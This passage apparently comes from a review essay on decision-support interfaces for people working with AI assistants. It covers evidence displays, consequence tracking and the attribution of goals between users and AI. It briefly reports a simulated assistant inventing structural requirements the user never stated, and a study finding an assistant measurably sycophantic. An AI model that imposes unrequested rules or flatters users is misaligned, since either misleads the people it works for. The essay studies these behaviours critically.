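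*TRACE* does not guarantee that the model will find every implicit dependency. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026), which describes another memory system, notes that wrong judgments about dependencies can cause unnecessary revisions as well as missed ones. In the factory example, a missed dependency would leave the analyst at 0.80 when she should be at 0.50, and an unnecessary flag would make her redo sound work. The system checks for alternative support, which would prevent a false alarm if the customers' complaints were in the record.

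The same links could stop an assistant from building on withdrawn evidence. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) describes a program that checks an assistant's proposed replies during a conversation. It follows every dependency link from the record of a reply and accepts the reply only if everything it reaches still stands. If the assistant had proposed the longer list of losses at turn 9, the program would have followed the links to the withdrawn log and rejected the list. The paper proves that the check covers every recorded dependency, but the proof does not extend to dependencies that nobody recorded.

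Evidence should stay in the record after it is withdrawn. *PACMI* (2026) applies truth maintenance to AI agents' memories and keeps superseded items because they are still the right answers to questions about the past. If the manager asks why the analyst blamed supplier B at turn 6, the answer is that the analyst relied on the log, even though the log was wrong.

The record should also keep any unfinished checks, as *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) recommends. If the analyst closes the chat after turn 8, the flag on the summary should still be there the next morning. The paper's tests also give a reason not to leave the repairs entirely to the AI. Given a list of unfinished checks, one model, GLM, completed the same repairs with fewer calls, but another, DeepSeek, sometimes spread an earlier error further.

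An accurate flag helps only if the analyst understands it. At turn 8, the interface could show her this message: "You withdrew the inspection log. The summary and the list of losses relied on it, and no other source supports them." She could then add new evidence, ask the assistant to redo the affected entries, or set them aside.

### Criticality

A person may also need to see how well a source supports each step of an argument in the first place. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a tool that shows this to people making decisions from long reports. Like *Rationalize*, the tool uses Paul and Elder's elements of thought, but it adds their standards for judging reasoning.

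Before building the tool, Chang and colleagues interviewed five professionals in banking, marketing, consulting, construction and finance, with an average of 14 years' experience. The participants also looked at rough designs and rated samples of AI reasoning. One complaint was that chat tools cite a report without pointing to the exact place in it, and one person wanted to know "which table and which data point" a claim came from. Three said they needed to see assumptions or compare alternatives. All five preferred reasoning arranged by the elements of thought to the reasoning text they had seen in chat tools. Four wanted feedback as concrete recommendations, while one preferred questions. These preferences shaped the design, but responses from five people to early sketches can't show that the tool leads to better decisions.

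The user gives Criticality a report and a question. The software generates the elements in a fixed order: purpose, key questions, assumptions, perspectives, concepts, a decision matrix, inferences and implications. The user can edit or approve each element before the software uses it to generate the next. In the paper's example, Marcus, a computer science student, uses a 290-page World Economic Forum report on jobs to choose a field. He sees how the software has interpreted his goal and can correct any misunderstanding before the software generates assumptions.

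For each assumption, point of view, inference and implication, the software retrieves related passages from the report and sorts them into five levels:

| Level | Colour |
|---|---|
| Explicit support | Dark green |
| Implicit support | Light green |
| Neutral | Grey |
| Implicit contradiction | Light red |
| Explicit contradiction | Dark red |

A thin bar beside each item shows the mix of levels, and clicking a piece of evidence opens the passage in the report. Marcus can see at a glance that an assumption has evidence against it, then read that evidence in context.

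Chang and colleagues replaced "explicit" and "implicit" with "strong" and "weak" on the screen to make the labels clearer, but the words mean different things. A report can state a claim explicitly on the basis of a poor survey, or contain excellent data that supports a claim only indirectly. In the factory example, the assistant's summary explicitly states that supplier B has the highest failure rate, so a display like this could label it "strong" support even though it adds no evidence beyond the log. The bar could also encourage double counting. If a table and the paragraph describing it both count as support, the bar will look greener even though there is no more evidence, unless the software groups passages that share an origin.

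Criticality also rates each element on nine standards: clarity, accuracy, precision, relevance, depth, breadth, logic, significance and fairness. A strip of nine icons shows the ratings in green, yellow or red, and hovering over an icon brings up advice. The user can ask for an automatic fix, compare it with the original and accept or reject it.

Marcus's goal gets a red icon for precision. The AI proposes a fix that adds technology roles emphasising leadership and continual learning. Marcus decides that this suits him and accepts it, and the icon turns green. His statement of what he wants now includes content that came from the AI. The green icon means that the software now rates the goal as precise, which it could do even if leadership had never mattered to him.

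The decision matrix compares options on several criteria. The score in each cell combines the user's preferences, the quality of the reasoning and the distribution of evidence, and clicking a cell shows the breakdown. One of Marcus's options is to specialise in AI and machine learning. He finds that contradictory data has reduced confidence in its score for how quickly he could acquire the skills. He can weight each criterion from 1 to 10 with a slider. The software multiplies each score by its weight and ranks the options by their totals, highest first.

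With a matrix like this, the ranking can change even when the evidence hasn't. Say keeping supplier B scores 8 for cost and 3 for quality, while replacing it scores 5 and 7. With a weight of 5 on both criteria, replacing B wins by 60 to 55. If the analyst raises the weight on cost to 8, keeping B wins by 79 to 75. Keeping B also wins, by 65 to 60, if she leaves both weights at 5 and raises its quality score to 5 after withdrawing the log. Keeping B moves to the top in both cases, so the display should show her whether the change came from her priorities or the evidence.

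At the end, Criticality writes an executive summary with a recommendation, the reasons for it and the trade-offs. Highlighted keywords link to the evidence in the report, so a manager who receives the summary can examine the case without starting from scratch. Criticality works from a fixed report, so to show a correction it would also need to keep the old evidence bars and mark which ones had changed.

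### What the comparison with ChatGPT found

Chang and colleagues asked 13 people to make two decisions based on documents and to write a rationale for each. Participants used Criticality for one decision and ChatGPT 5 Pro, a leading reasoning model at the time, for the other. With Criticality, they could steer and repair the reasoning as it developed, and they often preferred it to ChatGPT. Raters who didn't know which tool had been used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better.

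Each person used both tools, which removes some of the differences between people, and the raters did not know which tool had been used, which makes favouritism less likely. But 13 people is a small sample, and the study compared two complete tools. Criticality differed from ChatGPT in its structure, ratings, evidence links and decision matrix, so the overall result cannot establish how much the evidence display contributed. Criticality also produced its reasoning in steps, while ChatGPT reasoned for about five minutes in the example the researchers show.

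The paper's introduction describes the outcome as higher-quality decisions, but the raters judged written rationales. Someone can write a good case for a bad choice, especially with software that drafts a summary of the argument. If the factory analyst had used a tool like this before turn 8, she might have produced a clear, well-referenced case against supplier B from a log with the wrong labels.

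### Switching off weak claims by default

When Criticality finds evidence against an item, or too little evidence for it, it switches the item off and fades it. It also moves the items with the strongest support to the top. Only items that are switched on contribute to the next element, though the user can override the software's choice.

The default helps because language models make things up, and an invented assumption can affect everything that follows. Suppose the assistant assumed, with no support in the documents, that a new supplier could start within two weeks. If the tool switched that assumption off, the assumption could not make replacing B look easier in the decision matrix, even if the analyst was too busy to check every assumption herself.

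The analyst could also get a wrong result this way. An inspection log that lists parts and suppliers might contain no support for the assumption that a machine had drifted out of adjustment. The software would fade that assumption and leave it out of the later steps, so the matrix might compare several suppliers but not the option of repairing the machine. The claim against supplier B would rise to the top because the faulty log supports it. The analyst could finish without having decided to rule out the machine.

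Marcus uses the override as intended. He notices that the software has switched off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, and he opens the passage that weakly contradicts it. He decides that the assumption should reflect his own situation rather than the report's general picture, and turns it back on. He had to notice a faded item, wonder about it, and trust his own judgment over the software's. A user who did none of those things would accept the default without examining it, and the software would have too much influence even if the default were right.

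A safer design would treat missing evidence differently from contradictory evidence. It could switch off an assumption that the report clearly contradicts, but leave an unsupported one on with the label "This report has no evidence either way." The analyst would then have to decide about the machine herself. The decision matrix could also show a reminder such as "This comparison leaves out two assumptions", with a link to them. The record should show that the software switched off these assumptions, so that nobody later thinks the analyst did.

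### Opening the evidence

A link to the evidence is useful only if someone follows it. Chang and colleagues cite earlier research that found people tended to trust chat responses more than traditional search results, even when the quality was similar. People might be less likely to check a confident answer if it has a citation, because it looks as if it has already been checked.

People seem to value links between insights and the data behind them. *Narrative Scaffolding* (2025) describes a data analysis tool that provides these links and arranges the insights on a timeline. Participants reported significantly stronger support for revisiting their reasoning, exploring alternatives and defending their conclusions. One felt more able to defend their choices because the evidence came "from different places, not just one metric".

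That is a good reason for confidence if the places are independent. The factory analyst could have given the same reason after turn 5, when a log and a summary both pointed to supplier B. Participants' ratings measure how well supported they felt, not whether they examined the evidence or would have caught an error in it.

An interface that records which sources people open could mark a claim as "accepted, source not opened." This wouldn't necessarily mean the person was careless, since some claims aren't worth checking. Opening a source also doesn't prove that the person read it. A researcher could test more directly whether people check sources by planting a few citations that don't support their claims and counting how many people notice.

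Comparing the summary with the log at turn 5 would not have revealed the wrong labels, because the two matched. An interface could show this limit by marking the summary "matches the log" and the log "not yet compared with another source".

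## Showing how judgments of consequences have changed

When the analyst withdraws the inspection log at turn 8, the probability that supplier B is at fault falls from 0.80 to 0.50. She still has to decide what to do about B, and that also depends on the consequences of each option. Her consequence assessment is her view of what those consequences would be, how likely they are and how much they matter. It can change even when the evidence stays the same.

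People's judgment of an option can change for four reasons: they revise a probability, notice an outcome they had missed, value an outcome differently, or consider a new option. An interface that shows only the final ranking doesn't show which of these happened.

### One decision, five verdicts

Suppose replacing supplier B costs 400,000 euros whether or not B caused the defects. Keeping B costs 600,000 euros in scrap and rework if B is at fault, and nothing otherwise. If *p* is the probability that B is at fault, the expected cost of keeping B is *p* × 600,000 euros, so replacing B is cheaper when

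$$p > \frac{400{,}000}{600{,}000} = \frac{2}{3}$$

At a probability of 0.80, keeping B has an expected cost of 480,000 euros, which favours replacing B. At 0.50, the expected cost is 300,000 euros, which favours keeping B.

At turn 9, the manager argues that harm to customers should count. Suppose the analyst already knew that some bad parts reached customers, but had counted only the plant's own costs. The manager values the harm at 400,000 euros, which raises the loss to 1,000,000. The threshold falls to 400,000/1,000,000, or 0.40, so a probability of 0.50 now favours replacing B. Withdrawing the log also reversed the verdict, but it did so by changing what the analyst knew rather than what the plant counts as a loss.

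The verdict could change twice more if the conversation continued for two turns. At turn 10, the assistant points out that a new supplier's first batches may also have defects, which the analyst expects to cost 150,000 euros. At turn 11, an engineer offers to trace the mislabelled parts for 50,000 euros, which would establish whether B is at fault before anyone signs a contract.

| Turn | What changed | Probability that B is at fault | Expected cost of keeping B | Cost of replacing B | Cheapest option |
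|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.80 | 480,000 | 400,000 | Replace B |
| 8 | Probability | 0.50 | 300,000 | 400,000 | Keep B |
| 9 | Value of an outcome | 0.50 | 500,000 | 400,000 | Replace B |
| 10 | Newly noticed outcome | 0.50 | 500,000 | 550,000 | Keep B |
| 11 | New option | 0.50 | 500,000 | 550,000 | Trace the parts first (325,000) |

Tracing the parts costs 50,000 euros. There is then a 0.50 chance that the plant has to replace B for 550,000 and a 0.50 chance that it can keep B at no cost, so the expected total is 325,000. The cheapest option is therefore to trace the parts, which would answer part of the question the analyst asked at turn 1 and then dropped. The answer would be worth up to 225,000 euros to the plant, because without counting the cost of tracing, it would cut the expected cost from 500,000 to 275,000.

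A display that compared only turns 5 and 9 would show no change, since replacing B is cheaper at both. But the argument for replacing B relied at turn 5 on a log that the analyst no longer trusts, and now relies on harm to customers. A colleague who rejected the manager's valuation could have agreed with the conclusion at turn 5 but should disagree with it at turn 9.

### Labelling the reason

At turn 8, the interface could display: "Keeping B is now cheaper than replacing it because you withdrew the inspection log. Your list of losses has not changed." At turn 9, it could display: "Replacing B is now cheaper than keeping it because your manager added harm to customers to your list of losses. The evidence about B has not changed." The second sentence of each label helps the analyst decide what to do next. After turn 8, she can investigate the log. After turn 9, she needs to discuss with her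 manager how much the plant should pay to protect customers, because no log can answer that question.

Software can check the reason by restoring one number to its old value and repeating the calculation. Resetting the loss at turn 9 to 600,000 euros makes keeping B cheaper again, so the new value caused the switch. The effect of a change can also depend on the order in which changes occur. If the manager had spoken before the analyst withdrew the log, replacing B would have stayed cheaper throughout, even though the final numbers would have been the same. The label should therefore describe each step as it happened, without attributing a fixed share of the result to each change.

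The calculation also can't show whether someone has noticed a new outcome or started counting one they already knew about. The figure would still have been 400,000 euros if the analyst hadn't known that bad parts reached customers. The interface could prompt the manager with the question, "Is this new information, or something we knew about but didn't count?"

To show these differences, the record has to store probabilities and values separately. Criticality's decision matrix blends preferences with evidence. By contrast, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses separate ratings for each harm's severity, size and plausibility.

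An AI can change someone's values without changing their decisions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked with a language model that favoured either moral rules and duties or the best overall results. Each version shifted people's moral leanings towards the view it favoured. The shift towards rules went with more negative responses to social and political policies, but the shift towards results did not lead to systematic changes in attitudes or decisions. A display that tracked only attitudes and decisions would miss the shift towards results, which might still affect a later decision.

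### Comparing judgments factor by factor

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that lets a person compare their reasons with an AI's before either makes a final prediction. People used it to predict whether a US university would admit a graduate applicant. For each attribute in the applicant's profile, such as grades or recommendation letters, the person first set a slider to show how much that attribute raised or lowered the chance of admission. The AI then displayed its own sliders next to the person's.

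If the person gave the applicant's grades −5 points and the AI gave them +13, the assistant would point out the disagreement and invite the person to explain their view or question the AI's. Both could then revise their numbers, and the overall predictions changed to match. A yellow line marked each side's updated prediction, and a green line still marked the initial one.

A statistical model trained on simulated applications supplied the AI's judgments, while GPT-3.5 handled the conversation. The AI revised its view of an attribute with this formula, where *U* is its uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the person's argument, both from 0 to 1:

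$$\text{new AI view} = \frac{(1-U) \times \text{old AI view} + S \times \text{person's view}}{(1-U) + S}$$

With uncertainty (*U*) at 0.4 and the argument's score (*S*) at 0.6, the AI's view and the person's view have equal weight, so the AI would move from +13 to +4. Even with no uncertainty, the AI would move halfway towards the person's view if their argument scored 1. GPT-3.5 scored the arguments on qualities such as clarity, logic and evidence, so a persuasive argument for a false claim could make the AI less accurate. Thirteen of the 48 people who used the assistant were unsure why or how the AI had updated its views. A display of changed judgments should therefore explain the AI's changes as well as the person's.

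Of the experiment's 153 participants, 48 deliberated with the AI, 51 made a prediction and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and 54 worked alone. Each person judged four cases that the researchers chose for their difficulty, and on these the AI was right only about half the time.

People who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% of those who saw a recommendation and explanation. They did not do significantly better than people working alone. The deliberating group did better than the recommendation group because it accepted fewer wrong suggestions (47% compared with 65%). Both groups rejected a similar share of correct suggestions (32% and 29%).

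Deliberation also made people much less likely to move towards the AI's view. The median weight of advice was 0.085, compared with 0.538 for the recommendation group. This reluctance is sensible when the AI is wrong half the time, but it could lead to worse decisions with a more accurate AI, and Ma and colleagues caution that their results may not apply there. Deliberation was also slow. The median decision took 236 seconds, compared with 33 for the recommendation group and 23 for people working alone. The study did not isolate the effect of comparing factors, because the deliberating assistant also provided facts about other applicants that the recommendation group did not see.

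An interface that records only a slider's new position cannot show whether a person has changed their beliefs about the facts or their values. Because of bias in its training data, the AI gave applicants from the US +11 points for their country and those from Asia −4. Fifteen of the 48 participants noticed bias in the AI's views, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. The AI's points reflected a pattern in the data, and this participant questioned whether that pattern should count. Someone who moved the country slider to zero might doubt that nationality predicts admission, or might accept that it does and consider that unfair.

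### Finding outcomes that nobody listed

At turn 6, the analyst and the assistant listed the losses from keeping supplier B but not what could go wrong if they replaced it. The comparison was therefore one-sided, even if every item on the list was correct.

An interface can prompt people to look beyond what they have already considered. In *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, participants received instructions to consider different stakeholders, counterarguments, risks and alternative perspectives before answering an ethical dilemma. People who could use AI and people who had to use it received the same instructions, so comparing these two groups can't show the effect of the instructions. The analyst might also respond to such a prompt by repeating the losses she already had in mind.

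Reading stories may help people think of a wider range of harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model act out scenes between characters such as a doctor and a patient, then turn each scene into a five-sentence story. People who read the stories spread their answers more evenly across 17 types of harm than people who did not, whose answers were mostly about privacy and well-being (79.1%).

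A wider range of harms is not necessarily more accurate. A vivid story about a failed part could also make the analyst think the failure is more likely, even though the story isn't evidence that it will happen. The interface could add the outcome to her list but leave its probability blank until she has a reason to fill it in.

AI can also suggest whose losses to consider. The software in *ECHO* (2025) proposed so many stakeholders that its designers reduced the list to four for each case. For hiring, they kept applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, the developer and the company. Shortening a list like this can change the verdict. In the factory case, a list of the plant, its workers and supplier B would omit the customers whose harm reversed the verdict at turn 9. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) describes software that generates a separate risk profile for each stakeholder and explains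 where the profiles conflict. The factory interface could label the 400,000 euros as the manager's valuation, so that users don't assume everyone shares it.

People also need to see how an outcome affects their choice. *Foresee* (2026) describes a tool that previews what could happen if someone deviates from a procedure. One participant used a preview to check a step, but another did not see how it related to their own problem and wanted to know exactly what to change. "Harm to customers" would mean more to the analyst if the interface also showed that this harm lowered the threshold for replacing B from 0.67 to 0.40.

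### AI advocates and devil's advocates

Evaluative AI, an approach similar to *Rationalize*'s Advocate role, gives evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that this approach takes more mental effort, so people may prefer a simple recommendation.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants in an investment task with 21 people. One recommended funds to buy. The other asked people to explain their own plan, then returned their explanation with its feedback inserted in bold. The feedback assistant fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, while the recommending assistant gave people more new ideas and required less effort from them. People were evenly split on which they preferred. With only 21 people, the slight difference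 in outcomes is weak evidence, but the bold text is useful because it shows people which considerations the AI added to their argument.

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI devil's advocate with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three senior members and one junior member who leaned towards a different option. One task was to choose a contractor, which resembles the supplier decision. After every eight messages, the AI raised a counterargument, usually as a question. Junior members' average satisfaction with the process was 4.92 with this AI and 3.79 without it, but the groups' final decisions largely stayed the same.

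In another version, junior members could also send objections privately, and the AI would reword them and post them as its own. The junior members' satisfaction fell to 2.92, and they felt less safe speaking up. Some senior members gave the objections less weight because they appeared to come from an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This version deliberately hid who had raised an objection, so it would conflict with a reasoning record that names the source of each entry.

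*Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites an earlier study in which an AI devil's advocate challenged the majority view in a group. This did little to improve how well the group used AI advice. Users tended to treat the devil's advocate as a person, and the researchers suspected that this made them feel challenged and less willing to engage.

Bringing information into a discussion doesn't ensure that the group will use it well. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a study of 414 people choosing between candidates. Facilitation aimed at the whole group was best at bringing out information about the strongest candidate, but facilitation aimed at individuals was better at helping people reach the right decision with more limited knowledge.

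Ordinary AI chat can also moderate people's choices. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people said which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, and some then discussed them with an AI before choosing. The ordinary assistant was measurably sycophantic (it tended to flatter or agree with the user), yet it made choices less polarised on average. To learn whether a devil's advocate helps, designers should therefore compare it with ordinary chat as well as with no AI. They should also measure more than satisfaction, because junior members in Lee and colleagues' study were happier with the process even though the decisions hardly changed. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) warns that AI facilitators can give people a false sense of inclusion while steering the result.

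### When the numbers look too exact

A calculation like the analyst's can make a value judgment look more precise than it is. A supplier's quote and the manager's valuation of harm to customers might both be 400,000 euros, but the quote comes from a document and the valuation from a few minutes' thought. Once both are in the same table, people may forget the difference and treat a disputed judgment as a measurement.

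*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) raises a similar concern about AI advice on moral decisions. Models that rarely defer may push people to be decisive when they would otherwise hesitate. Its recommendations include showing several plausible answers with their frequencies and making clear whose values those answers represent.

In the factory, the manager may not need an exact valuation. At turn 9, with a probability of 0.50, replacing B becomes cheaper once the total loss exceeds 800,000 euros. Scrap and rework account for 600,000, so the interface could ask, "Is avoiding this harm worth more than 200,000 euros to us?" Someone who couldn't defend 400,000 over 300,000 might answer that with confidence. The threshold depends on the probability:

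| Probability that B is at fault | Value of harm to customers above which replacing B is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 400,000 euros |
| 0.50 | 200,000 euros |
| 0.60 | About 67,000 euros |

If everyone agrees that the probability is between 0.40 and 0.60 and values the harm at more than 400,000 euros, replacing B is cheaper at every probability in that range, so the group can stop arguing about exact numbers. If they value the harm at between 67,000 and 400,000 euros, whether replacing B is cheaper depends on the probability, which gives them a reason to trace the parts first.

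Ranges can also create false precision if people make them too narrow. Seeing a threshold may also tempt people to work backwards. A manager who already wants to replace B could justify it by valuing the harm at more than the 200,000-euro threshold. The interface could reduce this temptation by asking for a range before it shows the threshold, and keeping that range in the record. The threshold is also correct only if average cost is all that matters to the plant. If a loss of 1,000,000 euros would bankrupt the plant, the manager could reasonably replace B at a probability below 0.40.

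Some people may think it is wrong to weigh injuries against money at all, even using ranges or thresholds instead of exact prices. The interface could let them enter a rule instead, such as "We do not ship parts that could injure someone", and remove any option that breaks it. If the rule changes the verdict, the label should name the rule and the person who proposed it, without converting the rule into euros.

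## Tracing which changes came from the AI

Suppose the analyst closes the chat and writes her report on supplier B without copying a word from the assistant. Software that checks who typed each sentence would attribute the whole report to her, even though the assistant had proposed, at turn 3, deciding whether to replace supplier B.

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes two students. One types every word of an essay whose central argument came from an AI. The other sets every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI only to write out the text. A tool that detects AI-written text would flag only the second student.

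Attribution means assigning a goal, claim or change to the person, the AI or both. To tell these students apart, it has to cover goals as well as words. The person or the AI makes a direct contribution to a goal by stating or changing a requirement, as the assistant did at turn 3. Either one has indirect influence when it leads the other to state a requirement. At turn 6, the assistant proposed a list of losses that left out customers, and at turn 9 the manager added them. The manager supplied the idea, but might not have thought of it without reading the incomplete list. The reasoning record shows only the manager as the proposer, so it leaves out any influence the list had.

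### Asking people where an idea came from

The analyst could say which ideas were hers, if she remembered. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to come up with short ideas for solving problems such as ocean plastic waste, then write a sentence developing each idea. The participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they reread the sentences and said whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with the AI.

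The table shows how often they were right about the source of the idea.

| | Person wrote the sentence alone | Person wrote the sentence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person had the idea alone | 92.4% | 64.0% |
| Idea came from working with AI | 37.7% | 79.3% |

People did worst with the combination closest to the analyst's report, an AI's idea in their own words. They gave the right answer 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so they tended to claim the AI's ideas as their own. Developing an idea may make it feel like one's own. People's confidence was little help in spotting these mistakes. It averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas, compared with 85 when they had worked without AI, and it was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

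People also made the opposite mistake, often crediting the AI with their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence. Participants switched repeatedly between working with and without AI, which may have made sources easier to confuse than after one long conversation. They also had no chat history to consult.

Ram and colleagues call an intention "induced" when a system suggested it but the person comes to regard it as their own. They point out that systems seldom track who authored an intention once the person and the system have shaped it together, and suggest showing on screen where each intention came from.

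### Marking the text the AI wrote

Several tools show where words came from. *The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, an editor that highlights text pasted from GPT-4 in orange and displays its share of the document in a pie chart. Thirteen creative writers each wrote one story with this editor and another with a plain editor and chatbot. On average, AI-written text made up 3.48% of the stories written with HaLLMark and 13.66% of the others.

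However, the writers asked the AI for new content about as often with HaLLMark (6.3 requests per story) as without it (5.7). They may have taken just as many ideas from the AI but kept less of its wording. HaLLMark removes the highlight from any phrase a writer rewrites, and one participant said that watching the percentage encouraged them to change the AI's text. A lower percentage could mean that a writer thought harder about a passage, or only that they reworded it.

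HaLLMark also has a green highlight for text that the AI influenced but did not write. Writers apply it by hand, because Hoque and colleagues found automatic detection too unreliable. The writers marked 2.99% of their text this way. They can mark only the influence they notice, and the experiments with opinionated writing assistants suggest they would miss much of the AI's influence.

*Who Asked for This?* (2026) lists HaLLMark, DraftMarks and Grammarly Authorship among existing tools, and argues that a label of "human" or "AI" is too crude to distinguish between an AI's proofreading, revising and rewriting of the same passage. The paper argues for linking each request to the passage it concerned and the changes that followed. There would be no requests to link if the analyst wrote the report alone, but if she used AI, a reader could see whether she had asked for better grammar or for another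 argument against supplier B.

Images raise the same difficulty. *Who Shaped What?* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026) describes Roop, a photo editor in which the AI suggests changes to parts of a picture and people can also start their own with a brush. Afterwards, a heat map shows which areas involved the most back-and-forth. Of the 20 people who tried Roop, 14 rated their own contribution lower when the AI suggested what to edit. They tended to credit themselves for directing a change and the AI for the visual details. The heat map gives every brush edit the highest score, but earlier AI suggestions sometimes influenced what people chose to paint, so a brush edit, like the analyst's report, can look more independent than it was.

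### How CoTrace follows a goal

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (not the group that built IntentFlow) built CoTrace to find contributions that aren't visible in the final text. It treats a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements, each specific enough to check with a yes or no. In their example, the outcome is a full-day itinerary for Manhattan. It includes a narrower goal, a plan for the afternoon, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch. Anyone can check the finished itinerary for a rest stop, and software can search the conversation for the message that first asked for one.

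The analysis first uses a language model to split each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or setting a limit. The model labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. For example, proposing a constraint shapes the goal, and writing a draft executes it.

The model then lists the requirements for each outcome and records when someone creates, revises or deletes one. A requirement has to be binding, so "it must include a rest stop" counts and "maybe a rest stop" does not. Next, the software finds earlier turns that resemble the one where the requirement appeared. The model judges whether each action in those turns influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all. Direct influence scores 4 or 5, indirect influence scores 1 to 3, and the actions in the turn that introduced the requirement score 5. CoTrace then adds up the scores for each requirement,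 separately for each speaker and each role (shaping or executing):

$$\text{contribution} = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n$$

Each *s* is the influence score of one action that the speaker took in that role, and *n* is the number of such actions.

Suppose the assistant asks whether the traveller's parents get tired easily, and the traveller then asks for a rest stop. If the software labels the question as shaping and scores its influence 3, the assistant gets 3 of the 8 points for shaping that requirement and the traveller gets 5. If the software recorded only who proposed the rest stop, the assistant would get no credit.

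CoTrace reads both sides of the conversation and counts outputs that the participants agree to produce, so it could detect the goal the analyst accepted with "go ahead". It would be less useful for showing that she had stopped looking for the cause of the defects, because nobody cancelled that goal.

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations and judged 96.6% of the extracted goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels to be valid. This check did not measure how many goals or influences CoTrace missed. Six of the nine wrong influence labels named the wrong author. CoTrace was designed to find AI contributions such as working out the concrete requirements for a user's broad goal, but in some of these six cases it gave the user most of the credit for that work.

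Kim and colleagues also tested how labelling errors would affect their main results. When they added random errors to up to 30% of the labels, the AI's average share of goal-shaping changed by less than one percentage point. Errors that consistently favour one side could have a larger effect.

### What CoTrace found in real conversations

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations from a public collection of chats with commercial AI systems. The conversations covered programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models made 11 to 26% of the goal-shaping contributions, depending on the type of task, and did 96 to 99% of the execution. Kewenig and colleagues cite the 11 to 26% figure.

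The models rarely set the overall aim. They contributed more to narrower goals, and most of all to individual requirements. They introduced 33% of the requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis. Many were details users rarely specify, such as technical constraints and checks for correctness.

A small requirement can still have large consequences. If the assistant chose to compare suppliers by the number of bad parts instead of the proportion, the largest supplier might look worst simply because it delivered the most parts. The analyst would have set the goal, but a detail she never considered could determine the answer.

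Indirect influence grew after the opening turns, as more and more of the users' requirements followed from something the AI had written. The researchers classified 30 such requirements by hand, and in 18 of them the user had built on a draft, a plan or some background supplied by the AI. The factory manager may have responded to the list of losses in the same way.

The 11 to 26% may leave out some of this influence. CoTrace labels writing a draft as execution, so its formula would count a draft that prompts a new requirement toward the AI's share of execution rather than goal-shaping. The figure also reflects the models of the time, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o and versions of Gemini up to 2.5, and newer assistants may take more initiative or less.

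### How design changes the AI's share

Kim and colleagues tested whether the way people and AI interact affects who shapes the goal. They ran simulations in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. The tasks were planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper.

The assistant introduced 31% of the requirements in the basic version, 51% when the simulated user asked open questions and invited next steps, and 70% when the user gave only vague preferences. Vague preferences raised the share by 39 percentage points overall, but by only 32 and 18 points in the two types of interaction tested, so the direction of this effect is more certain than its size.

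In one simulation, the user mentioned that two mathematical navigation problems might be relevant to a related-work section. The assistant turned this remark into several firm requirements, including that the section be one continuous narrative with no subheadings, though the user had said nothing about structure. A person who then wrote the section to meet those requirements would be following a rule the assistant had made up.

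In another simulation, one assistant could search or edit without comment, while the other had to send a message before each action. The assistant that had to send messages contributed directly to 42.9% of the requirements, compared with 24.5% for the other. Announcing a plan gives an assistant a chance to propose something, so a designer who adds such messages for transparency might also increase the AI's influence over the goal. But CoTrace counts only stated requirements, so an assistant that works silently may make many of the same choices without them appearing in the analysis.

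The number of requirements created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result (−0.002). Assistants met 75.1% of their own requirements and 62.7% of the users', largely because they often announced a requirement and met it in the same turn. Without those cases, they met 61.5% of their own. A progress display that counted every completed requirement equally would make an assistant look more successful when it set itself easy targets. All of these results come from simulated users, who may accept or resist suggestions differently from people.

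### What changed when people saw the analysis

For the user study, Kim and colleagues recruited ten students who often used AI. Each used a chatbot to plan a one-day city visit for their parents. They then reviewed the conversation and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they and the chatbot had contributed to shaping the goal and to executing it. After examining CoTrace's analysis of the conversation, they gave the ratings again. The study had no control group.

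| Contribution rated | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Person's execution | −1.8 | 1.8 |
| AI's execution | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person's goal-shaping | +0.2 | 1.0 |
| AI's goal-shaping | −0.4 | 1.6 |

According to the paper's abstract, the analysis shifted perceived contributions by nearly 2 points. That shift was in people's ratings of their own execution, which only moved down. Ratings of goal-shaping moved in both directions, but on average people gave themselves slightly more credit for the goal and the AI slightly less. If people overestimate their share of goal-shaping, as Kewenig and colleagues suggest, one would expect the opposite.

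Kim and colleagues interpret the shift as a sign that people had misjudged their own contributions. To show that the second ratings were better calibrated, the researchers would have needed a measure of each person's true contribution that did not come from CoTrace. They acknowledge that people may have anchored on the scores they saw.

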